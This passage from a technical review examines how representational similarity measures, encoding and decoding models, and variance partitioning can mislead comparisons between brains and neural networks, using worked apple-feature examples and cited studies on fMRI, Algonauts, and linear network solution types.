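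They call the dependence on φ a confound but do not always consider it a defect. At φ = 0° each of the four test directions has its own neuron, and at 45° every response is shared between two neurons. A researcher who wants to know whether a brain uses separate neurons or mixtures would want a measure that distinguishes them. The dependence becomes a problem when someone treats a difference between RDMs as a difference in function, or concludes that an animal's abilities have changed because a cortical RDM drifts over weeks.

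### Errors in estimating the distances

The distances in these examples are exact, but in practice researchers estimate them from noisy recordings, which inflates squared distances. If the inflation is the same for every pair, it does little harm to a correlation, which is unaffected by an added constant. But it is often unequal. In the earlier example, noise added 4 to the expected squared distance between two apples that the monkey saw once each. Averaging the responses to each apple over ten viewings would reduce this to 0.4. Rarely shown apples would therefore appear to differ more from one another than often shown ones, even if the real differences were equal. The crossnobis distances described earlier remove this bias, although the estimates remain noisy.

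Two regions recorded on the same trials can also have similar RDMs partly because their activity fluctuated together. Dujmović and colleagues cite work by Henriksson and colleagues and by Cai and colleagues on such fluctuations, which spread across brain regions or persist over time. Comparing data from different trials or scanning runs avoids much of this shared noise.

CKA is also biased when there are many units and few stimuli, because it includes the similarity of each stimulus to itself. In a large table of random numbers, every row resembles itself far more than it resembles any other row. Two unrelated tables share this property, so their score can approach 1. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) compares random matrices with increasing numbers of columns and finds that the number of units alone can lead to misleading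 conclusions about real networks and brains. Debiased versions of CKA correct for this bias, and ordinary RSA avoids it by leaving out the diagonal of the RDM. The paper also recommends repeating the comparison with shuffled and random data.

The number of stimuli limits the precision of any score. The 92 images give 4,186 pairs, but each image appears in 91 of them, so one odd image can affect many distances. Researchers who treated the pairs as independent would be far too confident in the score.

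Schütt and colleagues designed their inference methods for this problem. They resample both the subjects and the stimuli to estimate how much a model's score, or its lead over a rival, would vary with new subjects and stimuli of the same kind. In simulations where they knew the correct model, they found that the methods were valid and that the conclusions generalised as they should.

This is a substantial advantage over reporting a single correlation, and it addresses the concern that a model matches a brain only by luck on a small set of images. It does not remove a confound that runs through the whole population of images. If shape and texture vary together in nearly all photographs, they will also vary together in a new sample, and a model that uses the wrong one will still match the brain.

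### What a similarity score implies about decoding

Similarity scores can also be interpreted precisely in terms of decoding, which gives researchers a reason to care about geometry. In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024), Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams proved that CKA and related measures quantify how well the linear readouts of two systems agree on average over many possible tasks.

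The link follows from the formula for ridge regression. When the penalty α is very large, the decoder's prediction for apple j becomes

f̂ⱼ ≈ (1/αn) Σᵢ (xⱼ · xᵢ) fᵢ

This is a sum of the known values fᵢ for all n apples, each weighted by the similarity between that apple's pattern and apple j's. The prediction depends on the neural activity only through the dot products, which a researcher can calculate from the RDM. Suppose the values fᵢ are random, so that every way of assigning numbers to apples is equally likely, and the researcher trains one decoder on each of two systems. The average agreement between their predictions, scaled so that its maximum is 1, equals the linear CKA score.

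A high similarity score is informative about function because it means that, for a typical target, a heavily penalised linear readout would produce nearly the same output from either system. This holds regardless of how individual neurons respond, and the researcher doesn't have to choose a feature in advance.

But the penalty and the averaging both give more weight to large signals. A network that encodes only colour, again with amplitude 3, therefore scores as very similar to the two neurons that respond with (3c, r). For a target that depends equally on colour and ripeness, c + r, the penalised readout is proportional to 9c + r for the two neurons and to 9c for the network, which is nearly the same. For the target "ripe", the two neurons' readout is correct up to scale, but the network's is zero. This failure barely affects the average agreement over random targets, which is 0.99.

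Harvey and colleagues showed that other penalties give other familiar measures. At the opposite extreme, a penalty of zero gives a form of canonical correlation analysis. The two readouts for c + r are then c + r and c, and the average agreement falls to 0.71 because ripeness now counts as much as colour. One can also average over only the targets that matter to the animal. For a monkey that chooses only by ripeness, the agreement between these two systems is zero.

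## What encoding and decoding models can and cannot reveal

A researcher can't tell from a similarity score alone which features produced it. With encoding and decoding models, the researcher first names the features or takes them from an artificial neural network, so the results are easier to interpret. But the researcher can then find only the features that someone thought to include, and may mistakenly credit a brain region with features that it doesn't encode in that form or doesn't use.

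### Choosing the features

An encoding analysis begins with a set of stimuli and a description of each one. The model has the form

x̂ᵢ = W f(sᵢ)

where sᵢ is stimulus i, f turns it into a list of numbers, W holds the weights and x̂ᵢ is the predicted activity. Researchers call the space of these lists a feature space. The function f can be very complicated, because the researcher usually fixes it before fitting anything to the brain data. In most studies only W is fitted, and the step from features to activity is linear.

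*Encoding Models in Neuroimaging* (Soto and Ashby, 2023) describes two feature spaces that Naselaris and colleagues tried on the same fMRI responses to photographs. One came from 10,921 filters, each tuned to stripes of a particular position, orientation and spacing. The other came from people's labels of what each photograph contained, such as a bird or a vehicle. The filters predicted responses in early visual areas well and in higher areas badly, and the labels did the reverse. If the researchers had used only the filters, the responses in higher areas would have looked almost unexplained.

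An encoding model can miss a feature that the researcher didn't include. If the researcher describes each apple only by colour and size, the ripeness signal ends up in the error along with the noise, and nothing in the output distinguishes the two. *Stacked Regression using Off-the-shelf, Stimulus-tuned and Fine-tuned Neural Networks* (Scholz, Bagga and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar case from the Algonauts challenge, a competition to predict the fMRI responses of four people watching films and television. The team gave a vision-language model the transcripts of a sitcom, without the pictures, and used its activations as features. The brain recordings stayed the same while the transcripts changed. With the plain transcript, the predicted and measured responses had an average correlation of 0.121. Adding speakers' names and notes on unspoken events raised this to 0.127, and adding scene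 summaries raised it to 0.136.

Researchers who take features from a network don't have to list them by hand, but the network may not have learned the relevant feature, or that feature may account for little of the variance in its activations. Scholz and colleagues, like many others, first compressed each network's activations with PCA, keeping between 100 and 2,000 components, which can discard a low-variance feature before the regression.

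### Fitting the weights

The researcher then fits the weights, usually with a ridge penalty and separately for each voxel or neuron. Because the fit is linear, it can miss a feature that depends on a combination of the listed ones. Suppose a neuron fires for ripe red apples and for unripe green ones, so its response is cr. If the four kinds of apple are equally common, the best weights for c and r are both zero and the model explains none of the variance, although colour and ripeness completely determine the response. Adding the product cr as a third feature would explain all of it. But 20 two-valued features have 190 products of two and 1,140 products of three, and the researcher has to guess which ones matter.

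Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out that fitting each voxel separately can also hide a weak signal, because the evidence is never combined across voxels. In an earlier example, a feature that explained about 1% of the variance in each of 400 neurons was still easy to read from all of them together. If the 400 were voxels, the feature would typically fail the test in any given one. Explaining 1% of the variance corresponds to a correlation of 0.1, which is about 3.2 standard errors from zero with 1,000 test stimuli, and a strict correction for testing 100,000 voxels requires nearly 5.

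The weights are a poor guide to what each predictor contributes. A voxel with no information about a feature can get a large weight in a decoder because it cancels noise in a more informative voxel. Kriegeskorte and Douglas show that the same thing can happen to features in an encoding model. The weights also depend on the regularization penalty, so a feature that gets a large weight under one penalty may get none under another.

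### Testing the predictions

A model with thousands of weights can fit noise, so the researcher tests it on data left out of the fitting. The choice of test data determines how far the conclusion extends. Accurate predictions of new responses to the same pictures support a claim about those pictures only. Accurate predictions for new pictures of the same kind support a broader claim, and pictures of a different kind are a harder test.

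Scholz and colleagues trained a language model further on dialogue from the sitcom, hoping its features would predict brain activity better. For one participant, the average correlation rose from 0.162 to 0.165 on another season of the same show but fell from 0.148 to 0.142 on a feature film. The differences are tiny, but testing only on the sitcom would have made the extra training look like an improvement.

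Researchers often compare a model's score with a noise ceiling, an estimate of the best score any model could reach given the noise in the data. This correction is sensible, but it can make an incomplete model look nearly complete. In the noisy version of the apple example, noise made up 17% of the variance, so the ceiling is 83%. A model that contains only colour explains 75% of the variance, which is 90% of the ceiling, and the missing tenth of the explainable variance is all the information about ripeness. If the researcher reports correlations instead, the same model scores 0.87 against a ceiling of 0.91, which is 95% of the ceiling.

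Even good published models leave some variance unexplained. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian-Based Interpretation of Nonlinear Neural Encoding Model*, predicted fMRI responses to photographs from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. Their models explained up to 74% of the variance in the best voxels and exceeded 80% of the noise ceiling in some. The remainder could reflect scattered imperfections in the fit or a feature that CLIP lacks, and the score can't distinguish between them.

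When researchers estimate the noise ceiling from repeated presentations, they treat anything that changes between repetitions as noise. If a monkey sees the same half-ripe apple ten times and eats it on five of them, the activity behind its decision counts as noise, and a model could reach the ceiling without explaining that activity.

### Dividing the variance among features

Having found that the features jointly predict a voxel, the researcher will want to know which of them did the work. A common method, variance partitioning, fits the model with each set of features alone and with both together. The variance unique to one set is the amount lost on removing it from the full model:

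unique₁ = R²₁₂ − R²₂

The shared variance is what the two sets seem to explain in common:

shared = R²₁ + R²₂ − R²₁₂

Researchers often draw these quantities as overlapping circles. Xiang and colleagues argue that the picture is misleading when the features are correlated, as they nearly always are in natural photographs or films. For two single features, the variance they explain together is

R²₁₂ = (a² + b² − 2abρ) / (1 − ρ²)

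where a and b are each feature's correlation with the response and ρ is the correlation between the features.

Suppose 90% of the apples are either red and ripe or green and unripe, in equal numbers, and the two kinds of mismatch are also equally common, so that ρ = 0.8. Three noise-free neurons would give these results:

| Neuron's response | Colour alone | Ripeness alone | Both | Unique to colour | Unique to ripeness | Shared |
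|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c + r | 90% | 90% | 100% | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| c | 100% | 64% | 100% | 36% | 0% | 64% |
| c − r | 10% | 10% | 100% | 90% | 90% | −80% |

The neuron that responds with c + r depends equally on both features and on nothing else, yet only 10% of its variance is unique to each. If the researcher chose apples whose colour and ripeness were independent, the unique shares would rise to 50% and the shared variance would fall to zero, even though the neuron had not changed. For the neuron that responds only to colour, 64% of the variance is counted as shared between colour and ripeness, though ripeness has no effect on it. The neuron that responds with c − r, which responds only when an apple's colour and ripeness don't match, has a shared variance of −80%, which no pair of overlapping circles can represent.

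Xiang and colleagues report that negative values like this one arise for half of all possible combinations of the three correlations. A shared variance of zero doesn't show that the features are uncorrelated. If two features correlate 0.8 and 0.4 with a response and 0.8 with each other, they explain 64% and 16% of its variance alone and 80% together, as uncorrelated features would. On held-out data, adding a feature can lower the variance explained, because the larger model fits more noise.

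Counting only unique variance as evidence for a feature, as a cautious researcher might, understates weak features that usually occur with strong ones. In the original two neurons, which respond with 3c and r, ripeness accounts for 10% of the variance when the features are independent. When their correlation is ρ = 0.8, only 3.6% of the variance is unique to ripeness.

The rule can also credit a feature that has no effect. Suppose the neuron responds only to colour, but the researcher's colour measurements contain random errors with a variance of 0.25. Ripeness then uniquely explains about 5% of the variance, because it helps correct the errors. Hand-written labels and network activations are both imperfect measurements of whatever the brain responds to, so a small unique share is weak evidence that a feature has an effect. Choosing stimuli in which the features are less correlated helps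 with both problems, but this is difficult with natural films.

### Predicting binary digits from decimal ones

Even a feature set that predicts new stimuli well may not be the one the brain uses. As described earlier, a regression without a penalty can't distinguish feature sets that span the same space, such as c and r on the one hand and c + r and c − r on the other. Soto and Ashby give the general proof. If one model's features are R and its weights are W, another model can use the features RP and the weights P⁻¹W, where P is any invertible matrix, and

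(RP)(P⁻¹W) = RW

so the two sets of predictions are identical. Researchers call it the feature fallacy to treat a model's success as evidence for its particular features. A ridge penalty rules out some of the alternatives, but Kriegeskorte and Douglas note that infinitely many remain.

Popov, Ostarek and Tenison (2018), in *Practices and pitfalls in inferring neural representations*, show that the problem extends to features that are not linear mixtures of one another. Their simulated stimuli are the whole numbers from 0 to 99,999. The simulated brain region has 17 voxels and represents each number in binary, one digit per voxel. The encoding model describes each number by its five decimal digits.

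The researchers fitted linear regressions on 90% of the numbers and predicted the binary patterns for the rest. On average, the correct pattern matched the prediction better than about 70% of the alternatives did, compared with 50% expected by chance. Although the region contains no decimal digits, this result meets the usual standard for successful decoding of new stimuli, and a researcher might conclude that the region encodes them.

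The prediction works because parts of the two codes are roughly aligned. The leading binary digit is 1 for numbers from 65,536 upwards, so it mostly follows the first decimal digit, and the model explains about 68% of its variance from the decimal digits. The last binary digit, which is 1 for odd numbers, depends entirely on the last decimal digit, but not linearly, so the model explains only 3% of its variance.

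Fernandino and colleagues rated words on five attributes, including colour, sound and motion, and used the ratings to predict brain responses to new words with a mean accuracy of 61%. They suggested that the brain represents concepts as combinations of sensory and motor information. Popov and colleagues reply that the brain regions involved might instead encode which words tend to occur together, since this correlates with the ratings. They do think the result counts against the hypothesis that the brain's code for concepts has only an arbitrary relation to sensory and motor attributes.

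If the researcher claims only that the region carries information about numbers, getting the format wrong doesn't matter, because binary and decimal digits encode the same quantity. But format determines what a later neuron can easily read. A single binary voxel shows whether a number is odd, while a linear readout of the decimal digits barely can.

When Popov and colleagues replaced the binary code in their simulation with one that substituted a different symbol for each decimal digit, decoding was perfect. The gap between 70% and perfect was a sign that the features were wrong. As a partial safeguard, they recommend comparing rival feature sets and checking how close the best comes to the noise ceiling, but noisy recordings make that gap much harder to see.

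### Information that the brain may not use

Decoders recover small signals that encoding models hardly detect, but they recover signals the system doesn't use just as readily. Many decoding studies rest on the assumption that if researchers can decode information from patterns of neural activity, this is strong evidence about what the patterns represent. Ritchie and colleagues call this assumption the "decoder's dictum" and argue that it is false, because what researchers can decode from a pattern is a poor guide to what it represents.

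A researcher's decoder and the rest of the brain have different access to a region's activity. A linear decoder can combine every voxel in the region, with weights chosen for the task. A downstream neuron could do the same only if it received input from enough of the pattern. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* makes the related point that how much information is available depends on how it is decoded, so a researcher has to consider how the brain's own receiver would decode the signal.

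Researchers can use activity in the brain regions that respond most strongly to faces to decode whether a person is looking at a house or a chair. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle, in *Representation with a capital ‘R’*, point out that this information would not help the brain recognize houses and chairs unless something downstream read it out for that purpose. They reserve the capital letter for information that the system uses.

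Researchers can compare a decoder's errors with people's errors to narrow down which brain regions people's judgements depend on. Soto and Ashby describe an experiment by Walther and colleagues in which people sorted photographs of natural scenes. A decoder trained on activity in the parahippocampal place area, a later visual region that responds to scenes, confused the same categories as the people did. The errors of a decoder trained on the primary visual cortex (V1) did not correlate significantly with people's errors. V1 carries plenty of information about scenes, but the pattern of mistakes suggests that people's judgements depend more directly on the parahippocampal place area.

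Carlson and colleagues used response times in a similar way. A linear decoder divides the space of activity patterns with a boundary, and patterns far from it are easier to classify. If people rely on the same information as the decoder, they should respond faster to stimuli whose patterns are far from the boundary. According to Soto and Ashby, the group found this relationship in only some of the regions from which they could decode the category.

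These comparisons are much better evidence of use than decoding accuracy alone, but they are still correlational. Decoding from a region that receives a copy of the signal behind the decision, like the spill-over area described earlier, would give the same errors and the same relationship with response times.

### Two regressions on one face area

An encoding model can predict neural activity well and still leave open whether the brain uses the encoded information. Prince and colleagues demonstrate this with the fusiform face area, a region of the human brain that responds strongly to faces. They took one person's fMRI data from the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large collection of responses to photographs, and averaged the activity across the region in the right hemisphere to give one number to predict per picture.

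The features were the activations of 4,096 units in one layer of AlexNet, an early convolutional network for recognising images. The researchers fitted two regressions to the same 1,000 pictures. One was an ordinary ridge regression, which tends to spread weight over many units. The other was a lasso regression that allowed no negative weights. Lasso penalises the total size of the weights, which sets many of them to zero. The two regressions made comparably good predictions on another 1,000 pictures.

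Prince and colleagues then compared the functions of the units that each regression relied on. For each regression, they switched off the 41 units in AlexNet with the largest weights, about 1% of the layer, and measured how much the network's recognition of each of 1,000 image categories declined. If the two sets of units had played the same role, switching off either set should have impaired recognition of the same categories, but the correlation between the two patterns of decline was only 0.149.

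Switching off the lasso regression's units most impaired recognition of categories such as trombones and balance beams, whose pictures tend to include people's faces. The ridge units mattered more for categories such as container ships and poles. The lasso result looks more like what one would expect from a face area. Prince and colleagues argue for such constraints because AlexNet's units pass on only positive signals, though they present this as a hypothesis.

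The experiment used one person, one region and one layer. The researchers also used the second set of pictures to choose the strength of each penalty, so that set was not an entirely independent test. Switching off 1% of the units may change the answer for only a few pictures in each category, which would lower the correlation. More importantly, large weights do not reliably show which units correspond to a brain region. Ridge regression's predictions may depend on hundreds of units, and the 41 largest weights may summarize them poorly.

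The two regressions predicted the face area about equally well but linked it to different parts of AlexNet, so prediction alone still could not settle which parts function like it. The interventions were on AlexNet, so they show what each regression predicts about brain damage, but not which prediction is right.

### Whether nonlinear mappings find more

If a linear mapping misses nonlinear features, a natural response is to replace it with a small neural network. The 2025 Algonauts results favour this. According to Scholz and colleagues, whose own entry came tenth, the top three teams all trained nonlinear networks to predict brain activity from the activations of existing models. They report that this raised the winning team's average correlation on an unseen season of a sitcom from 0.23 to 0.29. They conclude that the activations contain much more brain-relevant information than linear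 models may reveal.

The winning team, at Meta, has since made a stronger comparison. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger version of their nonlinear model, trained on fMRI recordings from 25 people. It predicted brain activity significantly better than a linear baseline on every dataset in that comparison. Both models received the same input features, so better features cannot explain the difference.

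Gao and colleagues obtained the opposite result with still photographs. They built two four-layer models that were identical except that one had nonlinear functions between the layers. Both predicted brain responses from CLIP's final layer, and their performance differed only marginally. In each of ten visual regions, the two models predicted largely the same voxels well. The correlation between their scores across voxels was lowest in V1, at 0.82. A high correlation does not rule out one model being slightly better everywhere.

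These findings can be reconciled. CLIP has transformed the image through many nonlinear layers, so a linear step at the end may be enough. Films add sound, speech and the passage of time, and the Algonauts teams had to combine features from separate networks that had not been trained together. They also had about 65 hours of training data for each person, which helps a flexible model more than a simple one.

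The competitors also differed in more than nonlinearity. The leading teams combined the results of hundreds or thousands of training runs. The fourth-place team used a linear model trained with more care than usual. It far outperformed the standard method, PCA followed by regression, and came close to the best nonlinear entries. Part of the apparent advantage of nonlinear mappings may therefore come from comparing them with weak linear ones. Scholz and colleagues leave open whether linear and nonlinear mappings capture different information or only different views of the same structure.

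Gao and colleagues also conclude that comparing the scores of linear and nonlinear models is an unreliable way to judge how nonlinear a voxel's response is. They propose measuring how much the slopes of the fitted nonlinear model change from picture to picture. By this measure, nonlinearity was lowest in V1 and highest in areas that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. But a voxel with a nonlinear response would score zero if its slope was +1 for half the pictures and −1 for the other half, because every slope is equally far from the average. The score also rises with the size of the predicted responses, although Gao and colleagues argue that this matters little in their data.

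Similar scores for linear and nonlinear encoding models don't rule out small nonlinear features. In the earlier example of three neurons, the monkey's choice depended on the product of colour and ripeness, cr, which accounted for 2.3% of the variance in the neurons' activity. A linear encoding model with colour and ripeness as its features would explain 97.7% of the variance, and a nonlinear one would explain all of it. With noisy recordings, few researchers would notice the difference.

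### When the mapping does the computing

The drawback of a flexible mapping is that it may compute the feature itself. A deep network given the retina's output could learn to tell new cats from new dogs, a task at which a linear readout should fail, by performing the processing that the visual cortex normally provides. Its success would then mostly reflect the network's own computation and reveal almost nothing about the retina.

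The same thing can happen with the earlier system that only copies two bits. If the researcher's decoder has two hidden units of its own, such as "X, not Y" and "Y, not X", it can recover perfectly whether the bits differ. Testing on new inputs would not expose the mistake of attributing this comparison to the system, because the decoder has learned the rule.

A researcher who uses an encoding model risks attributing accuracy to the features when it comes from the mapping. With enough data, a flexible mapping from raw pixels could learn to recognise faces and so predict activity in the fusiform face area, although pixels are nothing like that region's code. The comparison by d'Ascoli and colleagues held the features constant and changed the mapping, which shows that the features contain information a linear mapping does not capture. To find out whether the features account for the accuracy,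 a researcher would need to hold the mapping constant and replace the features with something simpler, such as pixels or the activity of an untrained network.

Kriegeskorte and Douglas rank methods by how flexibly they fit a model to brain data. Standard RSA, at one extreme, allows no fitting and requires the model's distances to match the brain's. A less strict method gives each unit of the model a single weight that applies to the whole brain region. Ridge regression allows the units to mix but discourages large weights, and ordinary regression allows any linear mixture. Small nonlinear networks are more flexible still. Each step can recover features that the previous one missed, but a successful fit then reveals less about the format of the code.

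Linear mappings are a reasonable default, but the restriction to them is partly a convention. Kriegeskorte and Douglas note that single neurons can also perform some simple nonlinear readouts, which a linear decoder would miss. How flexible the decoder should be depends on the claim. A researcher who wants to show that a region has lost all trace of a feature should use the most powerful decoder the data can support, but one who wants to show that the next neuron could act on the feature should use a decoder that does no more than that neuron can.

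## How the same function can rest on different representations

The two XOR systems and the four direction-coding neurons described earlier were individual examples of the same function occurring with different distances between patterns. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out how much these distances can vary without changing the function in a simple class of networks, and what prevents this variation.

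### Inserting a matrix between two layers

A two-layer linear network multiplies its input x by one table of weights, W₁, to get the hidden activity, then multiplies that activity by a second table, W₂, to get the output:

ŷ = W₂W₁x

Such a network can compute only linear functions, but researchers can write down every set of weights that performs a task as well as possible. Now take any invertible matrix Q. Multiplying the first table by Q and the second by its inverse gives

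(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x = W₂W₁x

so the output stays the same for every input. The hidden activity, however, changes from W₁x to QW₁x.

Suppose the input is an apple's colour and ripeness, c and r, each +1 or −1, and the network has to report both. The simplest solution sets W₁ and W₂ to the identity matrix, so the hidden activity is (c, r). With a semicolon separating the rows, let

Q = [3 0; 0 1] and Q⁻¹ = [1/3 0; 0 1]

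The hidden activity becomes (3c, r), as in the monkey's two neurons, and the second layer divides the first unit's activity by 3. Choosing Q = [1 0; 0 3] gives (c, 3r) instead. The squared distances between the four apples are:

| Pair of apples | Hidden activity (c, r) | Hidden activity (3c, r) | Hidden activity (c, 3r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ripe red and unripe red | 4 | 4 | 36 |
| Ripe green and unripe green | 4 | 4 | 36 |
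| Ripe red and ripe green | 4 | 36 | 4 |
| Unripe red and unripe green | 4 | 36 | 4 |
| Ripe red and unripe green | 8 | 40 | 40 |
| Unripe red and ripe green | 8 | 40 | 40 |

All three networks give identical outputs, but the RDMs in the last two columns correlate at −0.32. Q can also mix the units. With Q = [1 1; 0 1], the hidden activity is (c + r, r), and its RDM correlates at 0.5 with the one in the first column.

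### Four types of solution

Q can only redistribute information that the hidden layer already carries. A network may also carry information that its task doesn't require. Braun and colleagues divide input directions into relevant ones, irrelevant ones that vary in the training data without affecting the correct answer, and ones that never vary in training. For a network that only has to output an apple's ripeness, ripeness is relevant and colour is irrelevant. Size falls into the third group if all the training apples are the same size.

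This network could have the hidden activity (ac, r), where a is any number, and a readout that ignores the first unit. Colour accounts for 90% of the variance in the hidden layer when a = 3 and is absent when a = 0, but the network outputs only ripeness in both cases.

The four types of solution all have the lowest possible training error but differ in what else they minimise:

| Type of solution | What else it minimises | Possible RDMs |
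|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | Almost any |
| Least-squares | The size of the overall mapping, W₂W₁ | Almost any |
| Minimum representation-norm | The hidden activity and the readout weights | One, which the training data determine |
| Minimum weight-norm | The weights of both layers | One, which the training data determine |

"Size" here means the sum of squares. A general solution may give any response to an apple of a new size, whereas the output of a least-squares solution does not depend on size. Both leave a and Q free, so their representational dissimilarity matrices (RDMs) contain little information about the task. Braun and colleagues call such representations task-agnostic.

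Requiring a minimum-norm solution removes this freedom. In the ripeness network, a has to be 0, because any other value makes the weights and the activity larger without improving the output. In the network that outputs both features, the squared weights add up to 4 when the hidden activity is (c, r) and to 11.1 when it is (3c, r). The minimum weight-norm solution is (c, r) or a rotation or reflection of it, and these all have the same RDM. Braun and colleagues call these representations task-specific.

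To illustrate the difference, they gave a network 16 items, such as a pea, each coded as a random list of numbers. The network had to report each item's place in a hierarchy, for instance that a pea is alive, a plant and a vegetable. They found a general solution whose table of hidden activity, drawn as an image, is a picture of an elephant. The network still performed the task, but its RDM did not reflect the hierarchy. The RDM of the minimum representation-norm solution did, with items close together in the hierarchy more similar than distant ones. The RDM of the minimum weight-norm solution reflected a mixture of the hierarchy and the random input codes, so even the two task-specific types of solution can represent the same task differently.

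### What regression and RSA report

The type of solution can matter more to a regression than the function does. Take three networks:

- Network 1 reports ripeness and has the hidden activity (3c, r).
- Network 2 reports ripeness and has the hidden activity r.
- Network 3 reports colour and has the hidden activity c.

Networks 1 and 2 compute the same function, but a linear regression from network 2 to network 1 explains only 10% of the variance. A regression from network 1 to network 3, which computes a different function, explains all the variance.

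In simulations, Braun and colleagues moved networks at random among solutions of one type, then predicted one network's hidden activity from another's. Prediction scores were slightly higher on average when the two networks had the same function, but they depended mainly on the type of solution. When the functions differed, least-squares solutions were the best predictors and minimum weight-norm solutions the worst. When the functions matched, scores were lowest for predicting a task-agnostic representation from a task-specific one, because the task-specific network lacks the directions irrelevant to the task.

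The simulation used a random task with six inputs and four training examples, and scored each regression on the same examples used to fit it. If a hidden layer keeps the four patterns linearly independent, a regression from that layer can fit almost any activity on those examples, which raises the scores of task-agnostic predictors. Scores might differ in tests with more examples that were held out from fitting. Braun and colleagues present the simulations as illustrations and note that exact outcomes depend on the task.

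RSA scores that involved a task-agnostic network rose and fell unpredictably as that network's weights drifted, whether or not the other network computed the same function. Scores between task-specific networks stayed constant. But the score between a minimum weight-norm network and a minimum representation-norm network was imperfect even when they computed the same function.

The random walks are also relevant to recordings in which an animal's neural responses drift over days while its behaviour stays the same. A linear decoder fitted at the start of a walk soon failed, although the network's output had not changed. This could happen even with a constant RDM, because rotating the patterns can leave the RDM unchanged but still make a fixed decoder fail. The network stayed accurate because its own readout changed along with the hidden activity. A brain would need some way to make the same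 adjustment.

### Nonlinear networks

Nonlinear networks can also compute the same function with different representations, although nobody has a complete description of their possible solutions. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They then changed its weights so that the hidden responses to 1,024 training images together formed a picture of two elephants, while requiring the network to assign every training image to the same class as before.

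This requirement was looser than in the linear case because the network had to keep only its classifications, not its exact outputs, and did not have to keep them for new images. Braun and colleagues therefore also used changes that preserve the output exactly. They could increase a unit's input weights and reduce its output weights by the same factor, duplicate a unit and halve the output weights of both copies, or add units whose output weights are zero. These changes made the RDM task-agnostic but did not produce an elephant.

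Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) analyse such changes for networks with one hidden layer in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*. They show that all the changes they consider reduce to adding, duplicating and scaling the responses of individual units. As the layer gets wider, the range of similarity scores that a single function can produce grows to a limit that depends on the test inputs, the type of unit and the reference RDM, but not on the function.

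For ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged, this limit is often as loose as possible. If the number of test images is at most the number of pixels per image plus one, then in nearly all cases, for any reference, some version of the network scores arbitrarily close to 1 and another arbitrarily close to −1. With P test images, P(P − 1)/2 − 1 units beyond the minimum are enough. For the 92 images used to compare humans and macaques, that is 4,185 extra units.

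The simplest way to get a high RSA score is to add copies of the reference network's units to the layer, with output weights of zero and very large responses. These units have no effect on the output, but RSA weights a unit the same whether or not the network uses it. Distinguishing used from unused units would require intervening on them or, in an artificial network, inspecting the output weights.

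### Noise in the weights

If many representations can support the same function, there should be a reason a network or a brain has a task-specific one. Braun and colleagues tested three possible reasons.

A network's performance on new inputs depends only on the function it computes, so networks with any of the hidden activities in the table above perform equally well. Good performance is therefore not a sufficient reason to infer a particular representation. For linear networks, minimising the error on a second dataset provably still permits task-agnostic representations.

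Robustness to noise in the input fails for the same reason. If each input varies independently with variance σ², the expected loss is

(σ²/2)‖W₂W₁‖² + constant

which depends only on the product of the two tables, and Q cancels out of it. This kind of noise favours least-squares solutions, which still allow almost any RDM.

Noise in the weights themselves is different. With noise in both tables, and with a convenient choice of its scale, the expected loss grows with

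‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²

where X holds all the inputs. The first term is the size of the hidden activity and the second is the size of the readout weights, so the solutions with the lowest loss are exactly the minimum representation-norm ones, and the training data determine their RDM.

In the apple network, the hidden activity multiplies any error in a readout weight, so larger activity makes these errors affect the outputs more. Making the activity small can also amplify errors, because it requires larger readout weights, which multiply any error in an input weight. If every weight varies independently with a small variance σ², the squared errors of the two outputs add up to about 8σ² when the hidden activity is (c, r) and about 22σ² when it is (3c, r).

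Simulations with MNIST networks were consistent with this. Without noise, scaling units, duplicating them or adding useless ones did not change test error. As noise in the weights increased, test error rose faster in the changed networks than in the original. Duplicating units had a smaller effect because the copies' errors partly averaged out. Useless units increased the error because noise made their output weights nonzero.

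Real synapses are noisy, so robustness to noise is a plausible reason for brains to have task-specific representations, but this remains a hypothesis. Braun and colleagues suggest that such robustness, or training methods that favour small weights, might explain some of the similarity between artificial networks and brains.

In these efficient solutions, variance is also a reasonable guide to a feature's role, because the feature with the larger effect on the output has the larger share of the variance. If the network had to output 3c and r instead of c and r, its minimum-norm hidden activity would be (√3 c, r), up to rotation and scale, and colour would account for 75% of the variance. Theiss and colleagues prove a counterpart for nonlinear networks. Under certain conditions, choosing the smallest weights removes useless units and scales each remaining unit's response according to its contribution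 to the output, however wide the layer is.

This is consistent with the experiments in which an easy feature had ten times the variance of a hard one. A linear network has no hard features. In a nonlinear network, the theorem concerns the responses of individual units, and a hard feature may be spread over many units. The theorem also specifies a representation for each function, where a function includes the response to every possible input. Theiss and colleagues found two families of two-unit networks that solve XOR but respond differently to inputs between the four test cases. The two families' similarity matrices are almost uncorrelated, and choosing the smallest weights within each family would not necessarily make the matrices match.

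### What learning tends to find

Most of these results concern which representations are possible, and training may reach only a small fraction of them. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) proves an extreme case for deep linear networks. Almost all the best solutions in its model have representations that don't match. But stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each small random batch of data, in effect penalises large gradients. The solutions that minimise this penalty have the same representation in every layer of every network, apart from rotation and scale, even when the networks have different depths or receive linearly distorted versions of the data.

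They also list conditions that break the agreement, such as weight decay, steps so small that the penalty vanishes, and inputs that contain features unique to one network's data. Weight decay can break it even though small weights gave a unique RDM in the two-layer networks, because that RDM was unique only for a given set of inputs. Two networks that receive the same apples through different lenses could each reach a minimum weight-norm solution and still have different RDMs.

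Evidence from trained recurrent networks, in which activity feeds back into the same units over time, is mixed. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) reports that a preference for simple solutions can make networks trained on the same task converge on effectively the same minimal solution. It cites a study in which a large population of networks, all trained on one decision task, covered only a small part of the range of solutions compatible with neural data. An animal's brain could use a solution outside that part, so agreement among trained networks is not good evidence that they have found the animal's solution.

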